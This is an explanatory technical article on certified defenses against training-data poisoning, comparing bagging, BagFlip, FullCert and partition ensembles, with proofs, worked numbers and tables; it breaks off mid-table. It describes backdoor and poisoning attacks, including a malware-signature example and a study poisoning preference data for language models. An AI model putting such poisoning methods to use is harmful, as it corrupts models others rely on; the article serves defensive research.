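# Certifying models on discretized and real-valued features: what bagging-based and bound-propagation methods can prove

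## What does a certificate against poisoned training data guarantee?

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change its predictions. A certified defense against poisoning is a training method that comes with a mathematical proof, called a certificate, that no attack within a stated limit can change a given prediction. Other defenses, such as filters that remove suspicious training examples, come with no such proof, and attackers have found ways around many of them.

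Certified defenses differ in the data they accept. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data and takes a vote. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) calculates how far an attacker could push the weights of a single model. According to the FullCert paper, BagFlip "only works on discretized features", meaning numbers first sorted into a finite set of bins, while FullCert also accepts real-valued features.

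BagFlip requires every column in a table of blood measurements to be sorted into bins before training, so the model learns from the binned values and the proof applies to the binned table. For photographs, each pixel must have a finite set of brightness levels; the simplest example in the BagFlip paper uses two, black and white. FullCert doesn't need this step, but its proofs cover only very small changes. In the FullCert paper's tests on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the limit was 0.0001 per pixel value.

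### Attacks and certificates

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example from malware detection. An attacker adds a signature, such as a particular line of code, to some of the benign programs in a training set. The trained model learns to associate that line with benign software, so the attacker can get malware past it by including the same line. This is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. In a trigger-less attack, the attacker changes only the training data.

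Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite attacks that severely compromised a model's predictions by touching less than 1% of the training examples. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2025), in *MIBP-Cert*, which presents a second method from the FullCert team, point out that the same proofs apply to changes that involve no attacker, such as measurement errors and biased data.

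For a precise definition it helps to treat training and prediction as one function. Let A(D, x) be the prediction for the input x after training on the dataset D. A certificate for that prediction is a proof that

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x) for every allowed D′ and x′,

where "allowed" means within the stated attack limit. For a trigger-less attack, x′ is always x itself. For a backdoor attack both may vary.

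The third possibility, in which D′ is always D and only x′ varies, is test-time robustness. Here the training data are clean, the model is fixed, and the attacker alters only the input. In this older and more developed field, "certified training" usually means training a model to resist altered inputs and to make that resistance easier to prove. Such training gives no guarantee against poisoned data, as the FullCert paper warns. MIBP-Cert, a later paper by the same authors, has "Certified Training" in its full title, but there the term refers to changes in the training data. Because the term has both meanings, readers need to check whether D′ varies in a given paper.

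Checking the formula by training a model on every allowed dataset is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who may change 10 of 1,000 examples can produce more than 10³⁰ different datasets, and with real-valued features the number is infinite. A certificate therefore needs an argument that covers all the allowed datasets at once. Such arguments are usually conservative, so they can fail to certify predictions that no allowed attack could change.

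A certification method must be sound, meaning that it never certifies a prediction that an allowed attack could change. It is complete if it also certifies every safe prediction. Most methods for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They can fail to certify a safe prediction, so a missing certificate does not mean that a successful attack exists. Sosnin and colleagues achieve both properties by writing training and testing as a single optimization problem, but so far they have managed exact certification only for small, linear models.

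A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the certificate only shows that poisoning within the attack limit would not change it. When Lorenz and colleagues tested MIBP-Cert on a health survey with some missing answers, they certified 98.6% of the predictions, although the model was right only a little more than half the time. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at a given attack limit. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one version of BagFlip classified 93.62% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 75.95% against an attacker who could change one pixel in each of 0.5% of the training images, and 27.73% when the attacker could do this to 1% of them. These certified accuracies are lower bounds on the model's accuracy under attack, since some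 of the uncertified predictions may also be safe.

The definition assumes a clean dataset D that might later be poisoned, but in practice the owner usually holds a dataset that may already be poisoned. The proof also covers this case. If the clean and poisoned datasets differ by no more than the limit, a certificate computed on the poisoned one shows that training on the clean one would have led to the same prediction.

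### How many examples may change, and how far

An attack limit has two parts. The first is the number r of the n training examples that the attacker may change. If a table has 1,000 rows and the attacker may change 5, the poisoned share r/n is 0.5%. In most of this work, "change" means replace or edit, so n stays the same. Adding and deleting rows are separate powers that only some certificates cover.

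The second part is how much each of those examples may change. Four kinds of limit are common. We can compare them using a row of four features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, with original values (0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.40).

| Limit on the change to one row | A row the attacker may substitute | The change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 limit of 1: at most one feature changes, by any amount | (0.20, 0.50, 0.00, 0.40) | The third value drops by 0.90 |
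| ℓ2 limit of 0.05: the Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.05 | (0.23, 0.50, 0.94, 0.40) | Two values move by 0.03 and 0.04; √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.01: no feature changes by more than 0.01 | (0.21, 0.49, 0.91, 0.39) | All four values move by 0.01 |
| No limit | (1.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.75) | A new row takes the place of the old one |

The first and third rows of the table show why results under different limits are hard to compare. An ℓ0 limit of 1 allows one feature to drop from 0.90 to zero but forbids four shifts of 0.01. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 allows the four shifts but forbids the drop. BagFlip uses ℓ0 limits and FullCert uses ℓ∞ limits, and the FullCert paper says that this and the other differences make a direct comparison impossible. The paper plots certified accuracy for both methods, but each under its own kind of attack, and neither method's guarantee applies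 to the other kind.

Some of these limits can be converted into others. If each of d features moves by at most 0.01, the Euclidean length of the change is at most 0.01 × √d, which is 0.02 for the row above and 0.28 for an MNIST image with its 784 pixels. But an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit cannot be usefully converted to an ℓ0 limit, because even a tiny budget of either sort lets the attacker change every feature. Rose and Oprea (2026) point out in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that BagFlip's random flipping therefore cannot certify more than bagging alone against an attacker with an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit. Bagging trains many models on random subsamples and takes a majority vote.

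The two parts of the limit also trade off against each other. FullCert allows changes to every training example, so r equals n, but each change must be tiny. Plain bagging allows only a small r but places no limit on how the attacker changes those r examples. A full description of an attack must also state how far the attacker may change the labels and how far the test input, which Rose and Oprea list separately. BagFlip counts the label as a feature, so an attacker with a budget of one may change either one feature of an example or its label. Two certified accuracies are comparable only when all of these limits match.

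### Real-valued, discretized and categorical features

A real-valued feature, such as body temperature, can take any value in a range. A discretized feature places each real value in one of finitely many bins. With boundaries at 37, 38 and 39 degrees, a temperature of 37.9 goes into bin 1 and 38.2 into bin 2. A categorical feature, such as blood group (A, B, AB or O), has finitely many values from the start, and they have no order.

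Discretized and categorical features both have finitely many values, but they differ in two ways. Bins keep the order of the temperatures they came from, so bin 2 is closer to bin 3 than to bin 0. Bins also come from a measurement divided at boundaries that somebody chose, whereas blood groups do not. A thermometer error of 0.02 degrees can move a reading from 37.99 to 38.01 and so into another bin, while an error of half a degree may leave it in the same bin.

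BagFlip does not use the order of feature values. It treats every feature as one of the categories 0 to K, and its random noise is equally likely to replace a value with any of the others. It can therefore handle blood groups directly, and temperatures once they are binned. FullCert claims to handle discretized features as well as real-valued ones, yet the comparison table in MIBP-Cert, a paper by the same authors, marks FullCert as unable to handle categorical features. Both statements can be true only if "discretized" and "categorical" mean different things. Bins are ordered, so a range from 1 to 3 is meaningful, but blood groups have no order that would define a range from A to O.

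Cameras usually store each colour value of a pixel as one of 256 levels, so a stored photograph is discrete. Researchers still tend to treat pixels as real-valued because neural networks normally receive the levels as decimal numbers and the usual attacks shift them by small amounts.

### Two ways to obtain a certificate

Bound propagation starts with a lower and an upper limit for every number that the attacker could have changed. If the attacker could have changed a temperature by at most 0.1 degrees, 38.2 becomes the range from 38.1 to 38.3. The method carries these ranges through every step of training and ends with a range for each weight of the model. If all weights within those ranges lead to the same prediction, that prediction is certified. FullCert and MIBP-Cert both work this way. The guarantee is deterministic, apart from the computer's rounding errors, and applies to a single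 model trained in the normal way. It depends on that particular training run because, as Sosnin and colleagues state, the proofs assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training examples. The ranges are also over-approximations that contain every value the attacker could cause and some that no attacker could. This surplus tends to grow during training, which is the main reason Lorenz and colleagues could certify only small changes with FullCert.

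Voting ensembles rely on a few poisoned examples reaching only some of the voters. The owner trains many models, each on a random sample of the data, and predicts whatever most of them predict. If the winner's lead is larger than the number of votes that r changed examples could plausibly swing, the prediction is safe. This works with any learning algorithm because the proof does not depend on how the models work internally, but it certifies only the ensemble, not a model the owner may already have. It also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 models for each BagFlip configuration, and Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST. Even that many models give only an estimate of the vote over all possible random samples, so the certificates usually hold with high probability (99.9% in both papers) rather than with certainty.

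Some voting ensembles are deterministic. They split the training set into fixed parts that do not overlap and train one model on each, so a changed example can affect at most one vote. If the vote is 60 to 40, an attacker who changes nine examples can narrow it to 51 to 49 at most, and the prediction stands. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) refines this approach for attacks on labels by first certifying the individual models and then combining their certificates into one for the vote.

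Voting methods can also work without bins. Rose and Oprea combine bagging with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise added directly to real-valued features, and obtain certificates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits (ℓ1 limits the sum of all the changes). The restriction in the FullCert paper therefore applies to BagFlip but not to every method that counts votes.

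## Does bagging itself need discretized features?

Bagging alone does not need discretized features, because its proof depends only on which training examples end up in which subsample. It can therefore certify predictions on real-valued features, categories or any mixture of the two. BagFlip needs bins because it also randomly flips feature values. In their comparison of certified defenses, Zhang and colleagues list "Any" for the changes to training examples that bagging covers, but for BagFlip they list only changes to labels and to a limited number of features.

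Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to improve predictions on new data. Biggio and colleagues proposed it in 2011 as a practical defense against poisoning, but without a proof. Jia, Cao and Gong supplied the proof in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020).

### The certificate for random subsamples

For each model, the owner draws k examples at random with replacement from the n training examples, so a subsample can contain the same example more than once.

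Suppose an attacker has modified r of the n examples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n. The k draws are independent, so the probability that a subsample contains no modified example is

q = (1 − r/n)^k.

This expression contains no feature values, so a row with a wrong temperature is as likely to enter a subsample as a row with a wrong blood group, regardless of the size of the error.

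The votes come next. Let p_A be the share of all possible subsamples whose models vote for the winning class A before the attack, and p_B the share for the runner-up B. Subsamples without a modified example are the same before and after the attack, so their votes are the same too. The attacker can influence only the remaining share, 1 − q. In the worst case all of those models voted for A before and vote for B afterwards. The share for A then falls to p_A − (1 − q), and the share for B rises to p_B + (1 − q). Class A still wins if

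p_A − p_B > 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^k).

Jia and colleagues derive this condition from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two probability distributions apart. Their version includes two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/n^k and negligible in practice.

With k = 100, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the lead is 0.90, so 1 − q must stay below 0.45 and q above 0.55. The hundredth root of 0.55 is 0.99404, so the certificate holds for any poisoned share below 0.00596, or about 0.60%. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the certificate holds whatever the attacker does to up to 357 of them.

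The size of the subsample matters a great deal. The following table keeps the lead at 0.90 and varies k.

| Examples per subsample (k) | Chance that a subsample is clean when the poisoned share is 0.5% | Largest certified poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86% | 1.97% |
| 50 | 78% | 1.19% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.60% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.12% |

In practice, a small k lowers accuracy on clean data and often narrows the winning label's lead in the vote, because models trained on 30 examples make more mistakes than models trained on 500. Jia and colleagues used 30 images per subsample by default for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs.

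Their proof also covers attackers who delete or insert examples. With the numbers from the worked example, the certificate holds if the attacker deletes up to 2.28% of the examples or inserts up to 0.64%. Deletion is the weakest attack because it adds nothing harmful to any subsample, and modification is the strongest because it amounts to deleting one example and inserting another.

In their main MNIST experiment, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 convolutional networks on 100 images each. Certified accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 91.1% against an attacker who could modify, delete or insert 100 training examples. They also compared bagging with earlier certified defenses on the digits 1 and 7 alone, using subsamples of 50 images. With 50 poisoned examples out of 13,007, certified accuracy was 96.95% for bagging and 0% for the earlier methods. One of those methods relied on random flipping,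 so the team had to reduce every pixel to two values before applying it.

### Estimating the votes

The shares p_A and p_B refer to all possible subsamples. With k = 100, MNIST has about 10⁴⁷⁸ of them, so nobody can calculate the shares exactly. Jia and colleagues instead train N models and treat their votes as a random sample. They calculate a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B from the vote counts, using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion. These limits replace the true shares in the condition above. If the lower limit for the winner doesn't exceed the upper limit for the runner-up, the method abstains.

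An unlucky sample can make the limits wrong, and then a certificate may be wrong too. The owner chooses how much of this risk to accept. Jia and colleagues accept a probability of at most 0.1% that any certificate in the whole test set is incorrect. Because the same 1,000 models serve all 10,000 test images, they divide the 0.1% among the images and then among the ten classes, which leaves a risk of one in 100 million for each limit.

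Under such a strict requirement, the lower limit for p_A is only about 0.982 even if all 1,000 models vote for the same class. With k = 100, the largest poisoned share that can be certified is then about 0.66%. Zhang and colleagues found that bagging's certified accuracy with these settings fell to zero just beyond that point. More models would help very little, because the limit with an unlimited number of them is 0.69%, the share at which half of all subsamples contain a modified example.

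Jia and colleagues also prove that their bound is tight. For any number of poisoned examples above the certified number, there is some learning algorithm with the same vote shares, and some poisoned dataset, for which the winner loses or ties. Certifying more would therefore require an assumption about the learning algorithm. A real neural network may still withstand far more poisoning than the certificate covers, because the proof has to allow for a learner that switches its vote whenever its subsample contains a single modified example, and few real learners are that sensitive.

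### Bagging on original and on discretized data

Zhang and colleagues tested bagging with and without discretized features in an appendix to the BagFlip paper. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two malware detection datasets, EMBER and Contagio, discretizing each CIFAR-10 feature into four categories and each feature of the other datasets into two. Bagging produced certificates on both the original and the discretized data. The appendix plots the results, but the text does not discuss the gap between the curves.

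For MNIST, results from the two papers can be roughly compared because Zhang and colleagues adopted the networks and settings of the methods they compared with. On the original images, Jia and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 91.1% with 0.17% of the training data poisoned. On black-and-white images, Zhang and colleagues reported 90.83% at 0.13% and 85.45% at 0.27%; interpolating suggests a little over 89% at 0.17%. A difference of one or two points between separate runs means little, but there is no sign that bagging benefits from discretized features.

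Real-valued features need some care in preprocessing. People often rescale a numeric column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the owner calculates the mean and standard deviation from the full training set, one poisoned row can alter the input to every model, so the proof no longer applies. The owner has to calculate them separately for each subsample. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) corrects the error of using full-dataset statistics in training code adopted from earlier work.

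### Fixed parts instead of random subsamples

Deep Partition Aggregation, or DPA, is Levine and Feizi's version of the deterministic ensemble with one model for each fixed part of the data. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning data into a number, determines which part each example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder as the part's number. Each example's part depends only on its own content, so an attacker who adds or removes examples cannot move the others to different parts.

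This method also works with real-valued features. The hash can be any deterministic function of the example. The method requires a fixed order for the examples within each part, but anything a computer can store can be put in order. Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seed, so the same part always produces the same model.

Inserting or deleting one example affects one part and so at most one vote. If n_A models vote for the winner and n_B for the runner-up, the prediction withstands

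⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

insertions and deletions, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the earlier vote of 60 to 40, this gives at least nine. Editing an example can cost two votes, because the edited version may have a different hash and land in another part. Nine insertions or deletions therefore correspond to only four edits. If an edit cannot move an example, as when the attacker changes only labels and the hash ignores them, each edit costs at most one vote.

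The guarantee is exact because the method counts the votes of all its models instead of estimating them from a sample. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi trained 3,000 networks on about 20 images each. A single network was right 49.54% of the time, while the ensemble reached 93.36%. The ensemble correctly classified half of the test images with a certificate against 509 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, split into 50 parts, it did so for nine insertions or deletions, and it classified 70.16% of the images correctly without any attack. With 250 parts, the certified number fell to five because the individual models became too inaccurate.

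Levine and Feizi remark that their median certificate is larger than that of Jia and colleagues, but the ranking depends on the attack. Levine and Feizi's 509 insertions or deletions correspond to 254 edits, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' test, bagging on black-and-white digits certified 61.46% of the images against about 320 edits. The networks differed, so neither comparison shows which method is better.

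*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a possible explanation for the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to the conjecture, if even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to get a prediction right, no defense can tolerate much more than n/m poisoned examples in a training set of size n. Learning to classify digits takes far fewer examples than learning to classify photographs. If the conjecture is true, DPA with the most efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense. It remains a conjecture, and the most efficient learner for photographs is unknown.

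*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA with finite aggregation, which uses each example to train several models instead of one. The assignment follows a fixed pattern, so the guarantee remains deterministic.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, address a weakness of random subsampling. When the owner trains a limited number of models, chance may put some examples into many of the subsamples, and an attacker can then influence more than half of the models by changing only a few of them. Their remedy, hash bagging, assigns examples to subsets with several hash functions. If each model is to train on a twentieth of the data, one hash function produces 20 subsets, and each example belongs to exactly one of them. For 40 models, a second hash function produces another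 20, so each example belongs to two subsets in total. The owner can choose the number of models and the size of their training sets separately, which DPA does not allow.

Chen and colleagues also introduce a collective certificate, which gives an upper limit on the number of predictions in a test set that any single attack can change. A certificate for a single prediction is based on the worst attack on that prediction. But an attacker who wants to change many predictions has to do so with one poisoned dataset, and the changes that overturn one prediction may not affect another. Computing the collective limit is a hard optimization problem, so for larger tasks they split the test set into groups and add up the groups' limits, which gives a valid but looser limit.

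They tried this on Bank, a table with 35,211 training rows, using 20 Bayes classifiers and 10,000 test rows. For an attacker who could insert or delete one row, the individual certificates left 401 predictions unprotected, but the collective certificate showed that the attacker could change at most 282 of them at once. On Electricity, a table of about the same size, they used 20 support vector machines and allowed five insertions or deletions. At least 7,458 of the 10,000 predictions were guaranteed to stay correct, while ordinary bagging with 20 models guaranteed none once the attacker could insert or delete two rows. In both tests each row belonged to only one subset, so hash bagging split the data just as DPA does, and the improvement over DPA came from certifying the predictions collectively.

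### Later work on partitions

Several papers from 2026 extend partitioning to data that do not come as rows of features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts DPA to graphs, such as networks of linked documents. Examples in a graph depend on each other, so one poisoned item could in principle affect several parts. The paper avoids this by assigning each link to a part according to the features of the two nodes it connects, so that each link or label belongs to exactly one part. This assumes that the attacker changes only links and labels.

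*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to language models and tests how conservative the certificates are. The researchers manipulated 10% of a dataset of human preferences between answers, then compared one model trained on all of it with an ensemble of 20. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against the single model and 1.49% against the ensemble. The experiment covers one known attack and proves nothing about others, but it fits the view that voting often protects a prediction well beyond the certified limit.

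*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* certifies the individual models by calculating exactly how many changed labels each sufficiently wide neural network can withstand. A model that can withstand three changed labels therefore no longer counts as lost after the first. When the individual models were robust, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones, the reverse of the usual advice for DPA. Unlike standard bagging certificates, these guarantees depend on the learning algorithm.

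### The price of ignoring the features

Bagging works with any kind of feature, but its guarantee doesn't improve when the attacker can make only small changes to each image. A training image with one changed pixel counts as poisoned, just like one the attacker has replaced. On black-and-white MNIST, Zhang and colleagues compared bagging with a version of BagFlip that uses more noise than the one described earlier. When the attacker could change one pixel in each of 1% of the training images, bagging certified nothing, while BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 46.20%. Bagging did better when the attacker could change images without limit. With 0.53% of the training images poisoned, its certified accuracy was 61.46%, compared with 39.21% for BagFlip. Bagging was already ahead once the attacker could change eight pixels per image.

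The guarantee can be even weaker for real-valued measurements. If a faulty thermometer may have shifted every temperature in a table by 0.01 degrees, then r equals n and every subsample contains altered rows. The probability q is therefore zero, and bagging can certify nothing, however small the shift.

A certificate can cover many more changes when the attacker is known to be limited. Levine and Feizi also built a version of DPA for attackers who change only labels. Because the images can then be trusted, every model can learn from all of them, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, this version correctly classified half of the test images and certified them against 392 changed labels, compared with nine insertions or deletions for ordinary DPA.

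A second limitation is that bagging's certificate does not cover changes to the test input. It proves that A(D′, x) = A(D, x), with the same x on both sides, so it applies only to trigger-less attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes voting defenses as protection against backdoor attacks too, provided that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. The two positions are compatible. When a file with a suspicious line of code arrives, the owner can compute a certificate for that altered file, x′. The certificate proves that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′), so the poisoned examples did not cause the verdict. It does not prove that a model trained on clean data would classify x′ in the same way as the original file x. The added line may fool a malware detector even if nobody has touched its training data. Covering that case requires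 a further guarantee about changes to the input. BagFlip obtains one by adding noise to the test input, and a later method, PECAN, does so by certifying each model in a partition ensemble against such changes.

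## Why does BagFlip work only on discretized features?

BagFlip's proof relies on random flips sometimes turning a clean value into the exact value an attacker would have chosen. If a pixel can only be black or white, this happens often, so the votes on clean data provide a lot of information about the votes on poisoned data. A real-valued feature such as temperature can take infinitely many values, so a random replacement has practically no chance of matching the attacker's choice, and the votes on clean data provide no information about how the models behave at that value.

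### The algorithm

In Zhang and colleagues' notation, every feature has K + 1 possible values, so there are K values it could change to. The owner chooses a subsample size k and a probability ρ that a feature keeps its value. Each vote then takes five steps:

1. Draw k of the n training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Go through the features of every drawn example. Keep each one with probability ρ, and otherwise change it to one of its K other values, all equally likely. Each of those values therefore has probability γ = (1 − ρ)/K.
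3. If the attacker may change labels, flip the labels at random in the same way.
4. Train a model on the result.
5. If the attacker may change the test input, flip its features too. Then let the model classify it.

The owner repeats this about 1,000 times, and the label with the most votes is the prediction.

BagFlip adds noise only to the parts of the data that the attacker could have changed. If the attacker can edit only training features, the labels and the test input get no noise. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used k = 100 and set ρ to 0.8 or 0.9. With ρ = 0.8, each model trains on 100 black-and-white digits, each with about 157 of its 784 pixels flipped to the wrong colour. With ρ = 1, no pixels flip, and the method is plain bagging on discretized data.

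BagFlip's random flipping comes from an earlier defense. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) joined all the training features, all the labels and the test input into one list and flipped entries at random. They assumed that every entry has finitely many possible values because, in practice, labels are categories and pixels have a fixed number of brightness levels.

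Wang and colleagues reduced each pixel to black or white and trained 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of just 100 images of the digits 1 and 7. They could guarantee a correct answer for 36% of 1,000 test images against an attacker who changes at most two of the 79,284 pixels and labels in the whole list. They concluded that such certificates are possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness.

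Their method has no subsampling, so every model is trained on every poisoned example, and the certificate calculation grows with the size of the training set. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would need about 8,000 terabytes of memory for all of MNIST. In BagFlip, each model is trained on only k examples, so the size of the calculation depends on k instead of the training set size n.

### The proof in four outcomes

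Zhang and colleagues explain their proof with a toy example. The training set has two one-pixel images, and each model trains on one of them, so k = 1. A pixel keeps its colour with probability 0.8. Suppose the attacker has changed the pixel in one image from black to white. A model then has four possible training sets.

| What the model trains on | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data | Clean divided by poisoned |
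|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched image, pixel kept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The untouched image, pixel flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| The attacked image, showing black | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| The attacked image, showing white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The attack changes only how often the last two outcomes occur and creates no new ones. With clean data, the attacked image shows white only when the noise flips it, while with poisoned data it shows white unless the noise flips it back.

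Now suppose that on clean data the models vote for the winning class with probability p* = 0.95. The owner doesn't know which outcomes produce those votes and has to assume the arrangement that suits the attacker best. In that arrangement, the correct votes come from outcomes that become rare after the attack. The calculation therefore assigns the 0.95 to the outcomes in order of the ratio in the last column, starting with the highest:

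- The attacked image showing black takes up 0.4 of the 0.95 and is worth only 0.1 after the attack.
- The untouched image takes up 0.5 and is still worth 0.5.
- The remaining 0.05 goes to the attacked image showing white. This outcome is four times as common after the attack, so the 0.05 is worth 0.2.

The total is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the winning class still gets at least 80% of the votes after the attack. With two classes, it needs more than 50%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no arrangement of the votes gives a lower total. With more than two classes, a similar calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up's share, and the winner's lower limit has to exceed it.

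BagFlip's proof, like Jia and colleagues' proof for bagging, makes no assumption about the learning algorithm. The bagging proof treats every subsample containing a modified example as lost, whereas BagFlip's can still use some of them. In the toy case, the bagging proof would treat half of the models as lost.

### Grouping the outcomes of a real dataset

A single draw of 100 noisy MNIST images involves 78,400 pixels, so it has too many possible outcomes to list. Zhang and colleagues group the outcomes by two numbers, c and t. The first, c, is the number of the k drawn examples that the attacker has modified. The second, t, is the number of features in which the noisy sample differs from the clean data minus the number in which it differs from the poisoned data.

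All outcomes with the same t have the same ratio. The probability of an outcome is a product with a factor ρ for every feature that kept its value and a factor γ for every feature that flipped. Dividing the clean probability by the poisoned one cancels most of these factors and leaves

ratio = (γ/ρ)^t.

In the toy case, γ/ρ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. When the attacked image shows black, it matches the clean data and differs from the poisoned data in one pixel, so t = −1 and the ratio is 4. When it shows white, t = 1 and the ratio is 0.25. A feature the attacker left alone adds the same amount to both counts, so it doesn't affect t.

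Bagging determines how often each value of c occurs, because each draw hits a modified example with probability r/n. The flips determine how often each t occurs for a given c. The calculation then goes through the groups in order of their ratios, as it did with the four outcomes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the worst attack uses the whole budget, so one calculation covers all weaker attacks. The largest r that passes is the certified number of poisoned examples.

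BagFlip's counting method comes from work on test-time robustness. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) applied the same noise to the test input of a fixed model. They showed that the bound depends only on how many features the attacker changed, because every possible replacement is equally likely, so a pixel that moves by one brightness level counts the same as one that goes from black to white. This is why BagFlip's limit is in ℓ0, which counts the changed features.

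The number of groups is on the order of k²d, where d is the number of features. For MNIST with k = 100, that is several million. To shorten the calculation, Zhang and colleagues ignore groups with many modified examples, since these rarely occur. If k is 150 and the poisoned share is 0.5%, ignoring every subsample with more than six modified examples lowers the bound by at most about 0.00001. The certificates remain sound because the shortcut can only lower the bound.

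Training 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one GPU, about as long as for bagging. The certificates come from a lookup table with an entry for each combination of votes for the winner and the runner-up. Filling the table on one processor core took two hours with the shortcut and 85 hours without it. Bagging's table took 16 seconds. Some of the probabilities are too small for ordinary floating-point numbers, so BagFlip must use exact fractions. Every certificate also uses up part of the allowed risk of error, so the owner has to train a new set of models after a fixed number of predictions.

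### How the number of values affects the bound

The number of possible values enters the proof through γ = (1 − ρ)/K. If K is infinite, γ is zero and the ratio (γ/ρ)^t is either zero or infinite whenever t isn't zero. The counts behind t also become less informative, because a feature that the noise replaces with a random real number almost never equals the clean value or the attacker's value.

A larger K weakens the certificate. Computing time isn't the obstacle, since the number of groups depends on k and d but not on K. Zhang and colleagues don't calculate how the bound changes with the number of values, but this is easy to do for a small case using their theorem.

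Suppose the attacker changes one feature of the test input from a to b and leaves the training data alone. Let ρ = 0.8 and p* = 0.95, with two classes. If the feature has only two values, the noise turns a into b in 20% of the copies that the models classify. No more than 5% of all votes on the clean input are wrong. Even if all the wrong votes came from copies showing b, the models would still be right on three quarters of those copies. After the attack, 80% of the copies show b and 20% show a. The winning class therefore gets at least

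0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8

of the votes. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the same result in the form 0.2 + 0.15 × 4.

When a feature can take more values, fewer noisy copies of the clean input contain the attacker's value b, so the same 5% of wrong votes can cover a larger share of those copies.

| Possible values of the feature | Copies of the clean input that show b | Lower bound after the attack | Certificate? |
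|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.80 | Yes |
| 3 | 10% | 0.60 | Yes |
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.40 | No |
| 5 | 5% | 0.20 | No |
| 256 | 0.08% | 0.15 | No |
| Infinitely many | 0% | 0.15 | No |

With five or more values, the models could be wrong every time they receive b. With infinitely many values, the bound is p* − ρ = 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

Better models would not solve the problem. With 256 values and ρ = 0.8, the winning class would need more than 99.95% of the votes on the clean input, but under the MNIST settings, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models establishes a share of only about 98.2%. With infinitely many values, the bound would be just 0.2 even if the winning class were certain to get every vote.

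More noise helps. For a real-valued feature, the bound p* − ρ exceeds one half once ρ falls below 0.45, so the owner would have to replace more than 55% of all feature values with random ones. For a feature with two values, any ρ below 0.91 is enough. If the attacker can change two features of the test input, ρ must be below 0.26 for real values and below 0.76 for two values. These figures assume that p* stays at 0.95, which favors the real-valued case because models are unlikely to stay that accurate when most of their input is random.

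Zhang and colleagues don't explain why they allowed only two or four values per feature in their experiments, but the table suggests a reason to keep the number small. Backdoor certificates must also cover changes to the training data, so the true bounds are lower than those in the table.

### Attacks on the training data alone

Trigger-less attacks are easier to certify on features with many values, because subsampling gives protection that doesn't depend on the noise.

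To see how much is left, imagine two training runs side by side, one on clean and one on poisoned data, that draw the same examples. They can differ only if a draw hits a modified example and the noise fails to hide the change. For a single changed feature, we can pair the random flips in the two runs so that the noise fails with probability ρ − γ. The chance that a draw makes a difference is then (ρ − γ) × r/n, and with two classes the prediction is safe if

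(1 − (ρ − γ) × r/n)^k > 1.5 − p*.

With k = 100 and p* = 0.95, plain bagging certifies a poisoned share of up to 0.60%, as in the example in the previous section. Adding flips with ρ = 0.8 raises this to 0.99% for features with two values and to 0.75% for features with 256 values. The share is also 0.75% for real-valued features, because γ is already so small at 256 values that it hardly affects the result.

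This argument is simple, but it leaves out some of the information that the Neyman–Pearson calculation can use. The next table compares it with the full calculation and with a formula that Zhang and colleagues give in the appendix of the BagFlip paper as a quick but looser bound. Each entry is the largest poisoned share for which the method gives a certificate when the attacker changes one feature per poisoned example.

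| Argument | 2 values | 256 values | Infinitely many values |
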